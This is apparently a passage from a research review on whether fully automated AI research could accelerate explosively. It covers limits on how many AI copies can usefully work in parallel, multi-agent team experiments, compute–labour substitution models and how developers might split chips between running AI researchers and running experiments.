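Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example of such technology. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than this technology, which would explain why economists could leave the ceiling out of their models. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers far faster than people learn to organise them.

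Trammell uses an extreme case to argue that a developer could not have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. If each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Realistic research involves far fewer options, but training proceeds step by step, so finishing a run sooner takes faster chips or other technical advances, not just more chips.

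The ceiling can rise, since AI researchers can work on better tools for AI researchers. What happens after full automation depends on how fast it rises:

1. *At least as fast as the research input.* The ceiling never gets in the way, and the standard model's prediction holds.
2. *Faster than AI technology improves, but more slowly than the research input.* Progress still accelerates explosively, but it takes longer.
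3. *Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.* Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

If software efficiency has historically grown more slowly than research input, no explosion occurs on a fixed stock of chips in any of these cases. If it has grown faster, an explosion follows in the standard model, but in Trammell's model whether one occurs also depends on the ceiling. He does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion, and he expects automation to speed up research greatly either way.

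### What a ceiling would mean for rivals

Trammell is concerned with whether AI progress will explode, not with competition between developers. What follows for rivals is an inference from his model.

Suppose a leader can run 900,000 AI researchers and a follower can run 300,000, with equally good models and methods. Below the ceiling, the exponent is 0.8.

| Most researchers that can usefully work at once | Leader uses | Follower uses | Leader's relative pace |
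|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 900,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 times |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 times |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | the same |

If both developers have more copies than they can use, the leader's extra copies add nothing. If only the leader does, its advantage shrinks as the follower gets more chips. Both situations are plausible, since a small share of a large laboratory's chips might run about a million AI researchers. But nobody knows whether the ceiling on useful copies is closer to a thousand or a billion. A real ceiling would be more gradual than the one in the table, with each additional copy adding a little less than the one before.

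The leader could still use its chips to run better or faster copies. It could also raise its ceiling by developing better methods of coordination, but that advantage might not last, because the methods are largely software and working habits, which a rival can imitate without buying chips. Using the chips for experiments would only partly avoid the ceiling, because it also applies to experiments that have to wait for one another.

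### Copies that think alike

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell acknowledges that new copies can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects this to produce a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, though the number would still be finite.

But copies with the same weights tend to have the same ideas. Trammell calls this a severe limitation today, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins could.

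Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, saw this happen in real AI research. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and asked them to turn a raw language model with 4 billion weights into a useful assistant, with no advice on how to do it. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, the copies raised the model's score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version that the model's developer released.

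Within the first hour, all four copies were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit on the team was how few different ideas it tried. The copies may have agreed partly out of good judgment, since the alternatives they tried later scored lower. They also made good use of one another's work, and after hour 21 every new best model combined training from several copies.

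Trammell expects developers to overcome the similarity between copies eventually, because they can alter a neural network much more easily than a human brain. Further training could give each copy different knowledge and habits, until a team of AI researchers was more varied than a human one. A simple instruction may already help. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) told each agent on a team to claim an approach that no teammate had taken. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol then each started with a different way to build a very small program that recognises handwritten digits. When one found a better design, the others adopted it within ten minutes and went on to improve different parts of it.

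Trammell also points out that copies can become smarter instead of more numerous, and can develop better research judgment much faster than people do. This is a good reason to expect fast progress despite a limit on how much more copies can add. But it does not make the extra copies more useful, and a developer that relies on smarter copies is competing on the quality of its models.

### What happens as teams grow

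When agents share their findings, a small team's success rate can grow faster than its size. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Single agents completed fewer than 1% of their attempts. Teams of three that shared their findings completed 4.6%, the same rate as taking the best result from 13 agents working separately. Teams of five completed 8%, which would take 33 separate agents. However, the gains came from only four of the 25 games.

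In the digit-recognition task, the team of four produced a program of 1,957 bytes after 96 hours. The best of four separate agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution needed 2,461. The team trailed for about the first hour, while it spent effort on coordination. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's budget for a game among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent. Agents that communicated also did no better than agents working separately on a set of command-line tasks where they could not reliably tell which of their partial solutions was better.

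*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 agents working in parallel. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on 12 tasks that ranged from writing fast GPU code to formal mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every solution.

Adding more separate agents soon helped little. The first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Much of this slowdown is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents therefore adds less than the one before.

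Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Within a team, agents shared results on a forum and quickly copied whatever worked. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on its successes, but it draws a large team towards a single solution, while separate teams keep exploring different ones.

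The decline beyond 64 agents is weaker evidence for a general limit. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times per task, and in teams of 64 or more the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have moved the peak, as Trammell's model would predict, because the ceiling depends on the tools. But not every tool helps. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks shown, because workers had to wait for the manager.

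Good organisation can matter more than the number of agents. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 100 separate agents would score about 82, but the best of three teams of ten would score about 86. A follower with 30 well-organised agents would therefore beat a leader with 100 separate ones. If the leader also formed teams of ten, its best team would score about 92, putting it ahead again.

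Teams have a harder time when they must combine their work into one product. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents built complete programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, when the main agent could delegate to helpers, the share of hidden tests passed rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

The helpers contributed more on hard tasks, but not always because they worked in parallel. On one database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, it passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added 2 percentage points. Some of the apparent value of extra copies therefore comes from making up for careless work, and this part shrinks as models improve.

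The losses are largest when each agent holds only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared such teams with one agent that had all of it. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's performance, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder levels. Copies that share files would not start with this handicap, but each would still begin with only its own experimental results. Communication also takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose and then fell.

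### Measuring the exponent

None of these experiments gives a value for λ, because they measure scores on tasks rather than the pace of progress. A 10% higher score might require ten times as much research, or hardly any more.

Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small model from the NanoGPT speedrun more efficiently. They would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period, and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

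Giving each population the same fixed period only partly separates the effect of crowding from the slowdown of research over the years, because a larger population gets further in that time and so reaches the harder ideas sooner. Measuring how long each population takes to reach the same result would avoid this, since all of them would have to find equally hard improvements. If ten agents took 20 days to reach a given training speed and 100 agents took four, ten times the agents would have worked five times as fast. In the standard model, λ would then be log 5 ÷ log 10, or about 0.7.

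In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked at the same time on the design, optimiser and training schedule of a small language model, and found seven improvements in different parts of the training program. This suggests that at least some AI research can be divided well. *ENPIRE* (2026) measured the time to a fixed goal, as the calculation above requires, but in robotics. Each agent controlled a robot, and the agents tested different ideas and copied one another's successes. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the search for a training method that worked.

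Every new agent in that experiment came with its own robot. A test of AI researchers would likewise have to give each one its own share of compute for experiments. Otherwise, delays from waiting for chips would look like a failure to work together.

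## Can more AI researchers make up for too few experiments?

Even AI researchers that divide their work perfectly have to test their ideas on chips. Suppose a developer has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a thousand experiments a week. Most of the researchers would be waiting to run an experiment. They could use that time to think harder about which experiments to run and how to learn more from each, but it is disputed how much that would help.

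### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews on this question with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a 900-fold increase in research labour, with 30 copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed. The copies ran on their own chips, while the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

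Each researcher estimated how much faster a past project would have gone and how soon the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. They also assessed specific ways to get more out of experiments.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 5% faster |
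| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | a bigger gain than removing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another listed many things that AI researchers could improve, from the choice of training data to the numerical precision of the calculations, but expected every change to need testing.

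They disagreed about how much is wasted today. The optimists counted any experiment based on a confused question as a bug, and thought avoiding all such mistakes would save a great deal. AI researchers could also read the entire research literature, watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. The sceptics answered that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. They also expected little gain from removing bugs in large experiments, because teams usually find them in smaller runs first.

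Some work needs few experiments. One researcher said that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) more than a lack of chips does. Another suggested having copies of the AI work on hard problems and training the next model on what they produce, although producing enough text for that training would also take many chips.

These interviews are better evidence of what limits progress than of how strong that limit is. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their answers are also sometimes inconsistent. The fifth researcher estimated a gain of 3 to 10 times for progress overall, but their separate estimates for better experiments and better use of resources multiply to only about 1.5.

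### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With the letters changed to suit the subject, the formula is

pace of progress = [*w* × *E*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*E* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. Both equal 1 today, which makes today's pace 1 as well. The weight *w* measures how much the pace currently depends on compute. If *w* is 0.5, adding 1% to either input raises the pace by about 0.5%.

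The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes *E*^*w* × *L*^(1−*w*), the form Greenblatt uses, and more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

For example, suppose that *w* is 0.5, ρ is −0.5 and experiment compute stays at 1:

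1. With four times the labour, *L*^−0.5 is 0.5. The pace is (0.5 + 0.25)^−2, or about 1.8.
2. With 100 times the labour, *L*^−0.5 is 0.1. The pace is (0.5 + 0.05)^−2, or about 3.3.
3. With unlimited labour, *L*^−0.5 shrinks to zero. The pace is 0.5^−2, which is 4.

No number of researchers can make progress more than four times as fast as today. In general, the maximum speedup is *w*^(1/ρ), so if ρ is −0.2, progress can be at most 0.5^−5, or 32, times as fast.

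| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |

The value of ρ makes little difference when labour increases tenfold, but a large difference when it increases hundreds of times, as it could under full automation. If a developer with 900 times today's labour triples its number of AI copies, its research speeds up by 73% if ρ is 0, 23% if ρ is −0.2 and only 3% if ρ is −0.5. Tripling experiment compute as well would triple the pace in every case, so a scarcity of experiments may favour the developer with more chips.

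The interview estimates fit a wide range of values for ρ. A speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a speed-up of 20 to about −0.07. This conversion attributes the whole shortfall to scarce compute, although duplicated work among the copies would also reduce the speed-up.

The speed-up also depends on the weight *w*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. If companies divide this money sensibly, *w* is also about two thirds. That lowers the ceiling from 4 to about 2.3 when ρ is −0.5, and from 32 to about 8 when ρ is −0.2. Even with no ceiling, 900 times the labour would make progress about 10 times as fast, instead of 30 times.

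Most available estimates of ρ come from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI took theirs from a study of American factories that put σ at 0.7. That makes ρ about −0.4 and, with equal weights, the ceiling a little under 6. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. In the economic models of AI that Tadepalli reviews, σ is between 0.5 and 0.67, which gives ceilings of 2 to 4. But these figures mostly describe how companies replace workers with machines, which is a weak guide to how AI researchers could replace experiments with thought.

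### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. Any company buys more of an input that gets cheaper. A company that can easily replace people with chips shifts so strongly towards chips that they take up a growing share of its research budget, while one that needs both in fixed proportions hardly changes its ratio of chips to people.

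Assuming that companies get their research done as cheaply as they can, Whitfill and Wu derive the equation

log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope of the line through the data is then an estimate of σ. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023.

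| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu measured it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Includes people who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models, added up by year | Far below what companies really used |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024 |
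| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI, otherwise job advertisements and salary websites | Partly guesswork |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices per arithmetic operation | Requires guesses about which chips each company used |

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, compute and labour can easily substitute for each other, and the pace of research has no upper limit.

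Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to account for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. In this second version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

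The two versions disagree because they use different prices for the same purchases, and those prices moved in opposite directions. An arithmetic operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, and companies bought far more operations per employee, as we would expect if compute could replace people. But the largest training runs became more expensive, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies kept paying for these runs instead of switching to more staff, as they would if they needed both compute and researchers.

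Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu partly acknowledge a particular problem with the second. They set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which almost guarantees a close fit. In effect, the regression tests whether companies with the same training compute hired fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. They did not, but fast-growing companies may have had many other reasons to hire.

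The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below 1, the value at which a ceiling appears. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 does not clearly support easy substitution.

The compute figures are also far too small. This method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. σ would not change if every figure were too low by the same factor, but it could if companies' habits changed as they grew. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went on experiments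 and only 10% on final training runs, a very different ratio from one to three.

Current data can't show whether there is a low limit on what extra researchers can achieve without more compute, or no limit. Better evidence would come from a trial in which a company randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

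### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries overstate how tightly compute limits research. The ratio of labour to equipment in factories rarely changes by more than a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

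The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. That is about the most that the ceiling based on factories allows, however much labour is added.

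Davidson's other arguments concern how AI researchers could get by with less experiment compute:

- *Smaller experiments.* Researchers could work out which questions a small model can answer and save the large runs for the rest.
- *Better experiments.* They could generate better ideas, design sharper tests and stop a run once its result is clear.
- *More efficient code.* If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.
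- *Methods that need little testing.* They could improve the tools around a finished model, for example, instead of training a new one.

The strongest objection to a ceiling is that code can become more efficient. The ceiling exists only because *E* stays fixed while *L* grows. If better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, the formula gives twice the pace, whatever ρ is. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson answers that over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there was enough compute for fewer such experiments each year, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. The growing number of researchers may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would also be a case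 of labour replacing compute.

Davidson also thinks it too pessimistic to assume that unlimited superintelligent researchers would make progress less than ten times as fast as today, so he rules out values of ρ below about −0.3. This is the weakest step in his argument because it rests on informal reasoning and conversations with researchers. In Forethought's own interviews, two of the five interviewees expected no more than a 3.3-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour.

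A ceiling would limit progress only if every route to better AI needed large experiments. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so scarce compute would slow progress late in a software intelligence explosion, not at its start. Such an explosion would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that one will happen despite limited compute. Research could become several times faster and still fall far short of that increase.

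### Is today the right starting point?

Greenblatt objects, more basically, that these calculations set labour and compute to 1 today and give them equal weight, as if AI companies happened to have the two in balance now. The ceiling they produce depends entirely on that choice.

If ρ is −0.5 and the inputs really are in balance today, the formula implies that a laboratory with today's chips but only a hundredth of today's research labour would move at about a thirtieth of today's pace. Unlimited labour would raise its own pace about 120-fold. But an analyst there who assumed that the laboratory's inputs were in balance would calculate a ceiling of fourfold, which is far too low. Present-day forecasters could be making the same mistake. Greenblatt's thought experiment about companies with slower and fewer researchers relies on similar reasoning.

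The formula also treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if adding labour alone soon stops helping, adding compute alone should too. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working on the most advanced AI grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, yet they still spend heavily on them. Greenblatt therefore doubts that any ceiling is as low as ten times today's pace, though a formula in which compute can limit labour but not the reverse might still produce one that low.

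Davidson defends the starting point by arguing that the companies pay top researchers very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more chips, so both researchers and chips must still be valuable. But Davidson accepts that the history is evidence against the simple formula, and takes it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2.

The history is much less of a problem for a formula that counts experiments near the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments has not grown a hundred-million-fold and may even have fallen, as Davidson argued earlier, so companies would have had to spend more and more on compute to keep it constant. Like the two estimates of σ, Greenblatt's objection therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow in size with the models to be useful.

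### Whether experiments can stay small

One interviewee in 2024 warned that some methods work only in large models. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for instance, might not improve GPT-2, even though it works for GPT-3. Research since then suggests that careful small experiments can predict a good deal about large models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models got a bad reputation largely because researchers tuned them poorly. Small models are more sensitive than large ones to the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how far each step changes the weights. The team trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tried to predict the error of models with up to 268 million. They found no reliable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size. With 64 they could see one, and with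 256 it was accurate.

Such a search takes little computation, because a training run with one billion weights uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. As a test, Lourie and colleagues asked where in a language model to place the steps that keep its numbers in a stable range, a question the field had needed nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer with about as much computation as five runs with one billion weights each. Labour replaced compute here, since they did patient work on small models instead of running large experiments.

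The test was easier than real research because Lourie and colleagues already knew the accepted answer. Their results also needed interpretation, because one way of extending the curves beyond the tested sizes eventually favored the rejected design. They relied instead on the results near their data and on how hard each design was to tune. They warn that small errors grow quickly over long extrapolations. They are optimistic only about testing changes to the model, because small experiments are still poor at predicting the effects of different training data.

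*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which tested how often to repeat a limited set of training data, gives an example of that difficulty. Among models with about 50 million weights, 16 repetitions worked best, and extending the trend from the two smallest sizes gave a prediction of 24 for a model with 80 million. The best number for that model was actually eight. Eight also beat 16 in all twelve comparisons at 520 million weights, although those runs did not use equal amounts of computation. The 80-million model was therefore a good guide to one more than six times its size, but the trend from the smaller models wrongly suggested that the best number would rise with size.

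Commercial developers work at larger scales. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested every proposed change to its training on a series of smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion active weights. The final model has 23 billion. For each change, the company calculated how much computation the old method would have needed to get the same result, and treated differences of less than 5% as noise. Predictions from the smaller models held across a ten-thousand-fold range of computation, and the final model performed as predicted.

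Reflection AI found that experiments on models with fewer than 500 million active weights gave little useful signal. Each model on the ladder trained on data in proportion to its size, so computation grew with the square of the number of weights. The smallest useful experiment therefore took about 1/2,200 of the computation of the final run, and an experiment on the largest model on the ladder took about 1/15. With the computation of one final run, a developer could screen thousands of ideas on the smallest useful model but confirm only about 15 on the largest.

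Whether thousands of ideas are enough for a million AI researchers depends on how large a model a useful experiment needs as the largest models grow. If 500 million weights remain enough, the smallest useful experiment takes an ever smaller fraction of the computing power used in the largest run, and extra researchers can keep finding work. If the minimum rises in step with the largest models, the number of useful experiments stays about the same, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. We can't determine which is true from Reflection AI's single ladder.

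One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite points towards the less favourable case. By this estimate, better algorithms have made the early, most general stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly 100-fold and less than 8-fold. Testing changes on a ladder of model sizes can catch some of the difference, because it reveals changes whose benefits grow from one size to the next. Improvements that appear only near the top of the ladder need large experiments, so the supply of chips would limit how quickly they could be tested, however many researchers there were.

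## How would a developer divide its chips between researchers and experiments?

A developer that is short of compute for experiments can free some up by running fewer AI researchers, because a chip cannot run both at the same time. Moving a chip to the other use speeds up research if the chip would add more there, so the best split is the one where an extra chip would add equally to progress in either use.

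### The simplest case

Suppose AI does all the research, and research input depends on chips in this way:

research input = (experiment compute)^0.7 × (chips running researchers)^0.3

With these exponents, 1% more experiment compute raises research input by about 0.7%, and 1% more chips for researchers raise it by about 0.3%. Consider a developer that has 100,000 chips for the two uses and splits them equally:

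1. Moving 1,000 chips to experiments increases experiment compute by 2%, which adds 1.4% to research input.
2. The move also takes away 2% of the chips running researchers, which costs 0.6%. The developer gains overall, so it should keep going.
3. Once it has 70,000 chips on experiments and 30,000 on researchers, moving another 1,000 would add 1% and cost 1%, so it should stop.

The best split gives each use a share of the chips equal to its exponent, here 70% for experiments and 30% for researchers. A 50–50 split produces 8% less research input, the same loss as having 8% fewer chips. The loss is small because, near the best split, an extra chip adds almost as much in one use as in the other. Giving experiments 85% of the chips reduces research input by only 7%, but giving them 95% reduces it by 28%.

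These exponents are only an example. Greenblatt's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45, Cotra's gives it 0.5, and Ho and Whitfill's guess about research budgets suggests two thirds. If AI copies took the place of human labour in these formulas, running the copies would take between about 33% and 55% of the chips.

In this simplest case, the best split does not depend on how many chips the developer has or how good its software is. If each chip could run twice as many researchers, research would speed up, but 70% of the chips should still go to experiments.

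### When one cannot easily replace the other

The split does change with better software if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is not 1. Suppose 70–30 is the best split today, and software then improves until each chip can run *a* times as many researchers. The best ratio becomes

experiment chips ÷ researcher chips = (7/3) × *a*^(1 − σ)

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Best share for experiments today | With 10 times the researchers per chip | With 100 times |
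|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.67 | 70% | 83% | 92% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 42% | 19% |

If researchers can't easily make up for missing experiments (σ below 1), researchers that take little computing power to run soon outnumber the experiments available to them, and the developer should give more chips to experiments. If they can (σ above 1), it should give more chips to researchers. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle which way the split would move.

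A poor split also loses more research input when researchers and experiments are hard to substitute for each other. Splitting the chips equally loses 11% if σ is 0.67, and 29% if the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

### AI 2027's allocation

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 projects how the leading company would divide its chips. Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast."

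| Use of chips | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share for running researchers stops at 6% because Dean expects a higher share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. This reasoning follows the allocation rule, but Dean does not calculate where the balance lies. The number of copies in the scenario depends on the 6% figure, so it is no more certain than the table.

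In early 2027, experiments get 70% of the chips that Dean assigns to the two uses, the same share as in the simplest case. By the end of the year they get 85%. In the formula for changing software, that shift corresponds to a σ of about 0.4 if each chip does five times as much research work as before, or 0.8 if it does a hundred times as much. Dean has the average model shrink to a fifth of its size over the year while becoming far more capable, so either increase is possible. Both values of σ are below 1, which fits Dean's view that experiments become the bottleneck.

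The additional compute for experiments comes from serving customers less and doing fewer training runs. Dean expects the company to delay releasing its best models so that it can use them for its own research, and to do no large pretraining runs in 2027. (Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training.) The company's total compute also grows from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027, and 6% of that is about 900,000.

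Chips are not fully interchangeable. Dean assumes that the company runs most of its AI researchers on chips built for running models. A developer partly decides the split when it orders such chips, perhaps years before it knows how many researchers it needs.

### How laboratories have used their chips

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers, according to Epoch AI. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of the research costs over.

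Final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, where the share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Only part of the rest went to experiments, because it also paid for generating training data and training models that the companies never released.

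Denain and Wu measured spending rather than the amount of arithmetic the chips performed. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, since chips often sit idle between runs or while researchers fix bugs. But spending is the better measure of how a developer divides its chips, because an idle chip reserved for an experiment can't run an AI researcher.

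Dean's figures for 2024 are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, and all other research and development took 66%. Dean puts training runs at 40%, and experiments, data generation and AI researchers together at 25%. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts only the runs that produced released models. But Dean's 4% for experiments still looks too low. If it is, the projected rise to 35% would be smaller than it seems.

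Dean also expected the share of compute used to serve customers to fall in 2025, but at OpenAI it rose from about a quarter to about half. OpenAI's spending on research compute still grew, to a projected $9 billion. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025 and $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to include its research compute. The share for customers was therefore 40%, compared with Dean's 30%.

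None of these figures separates out the chips that run AI researchers. The best clue from 2026 is in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that model, which reports that the share of research compute running the company's own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share, but it must have been 1% or less at the start, since no share can exceed 100%.

The share may still be small. Suppose OpenAI's research organisation had 2,000 people, an invented number, and each used about $600,000 worth of AI a year at list prices, in line with the median in OpenAI's November figures. Their combined use would come to $1.2 billion, about 2% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Dean's guess for 2026 was 4%. The real cost could be below list price, which would lower the 2% estimate, but the heaviest users spend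 far more than the median, which would raise it.

In the simplest case the best split never changes, so a 100-fold increase suggests that the models became useful for much more of the work. Projecting today's split onto a laboratory where AI does all the research would be a mistake.

Developers can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Within a week, Astra models' chip use fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, though these may have been less valuable than the work that stopped.

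### Experiment, inference and training compute

Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as three separate inputs. Inference compute here means the chips that run AI researchers. Experiment and inference compute both help produce better algorithms, and training compute makes the next model more capable. A shortage of any of the three can weaken the software feedback loop.

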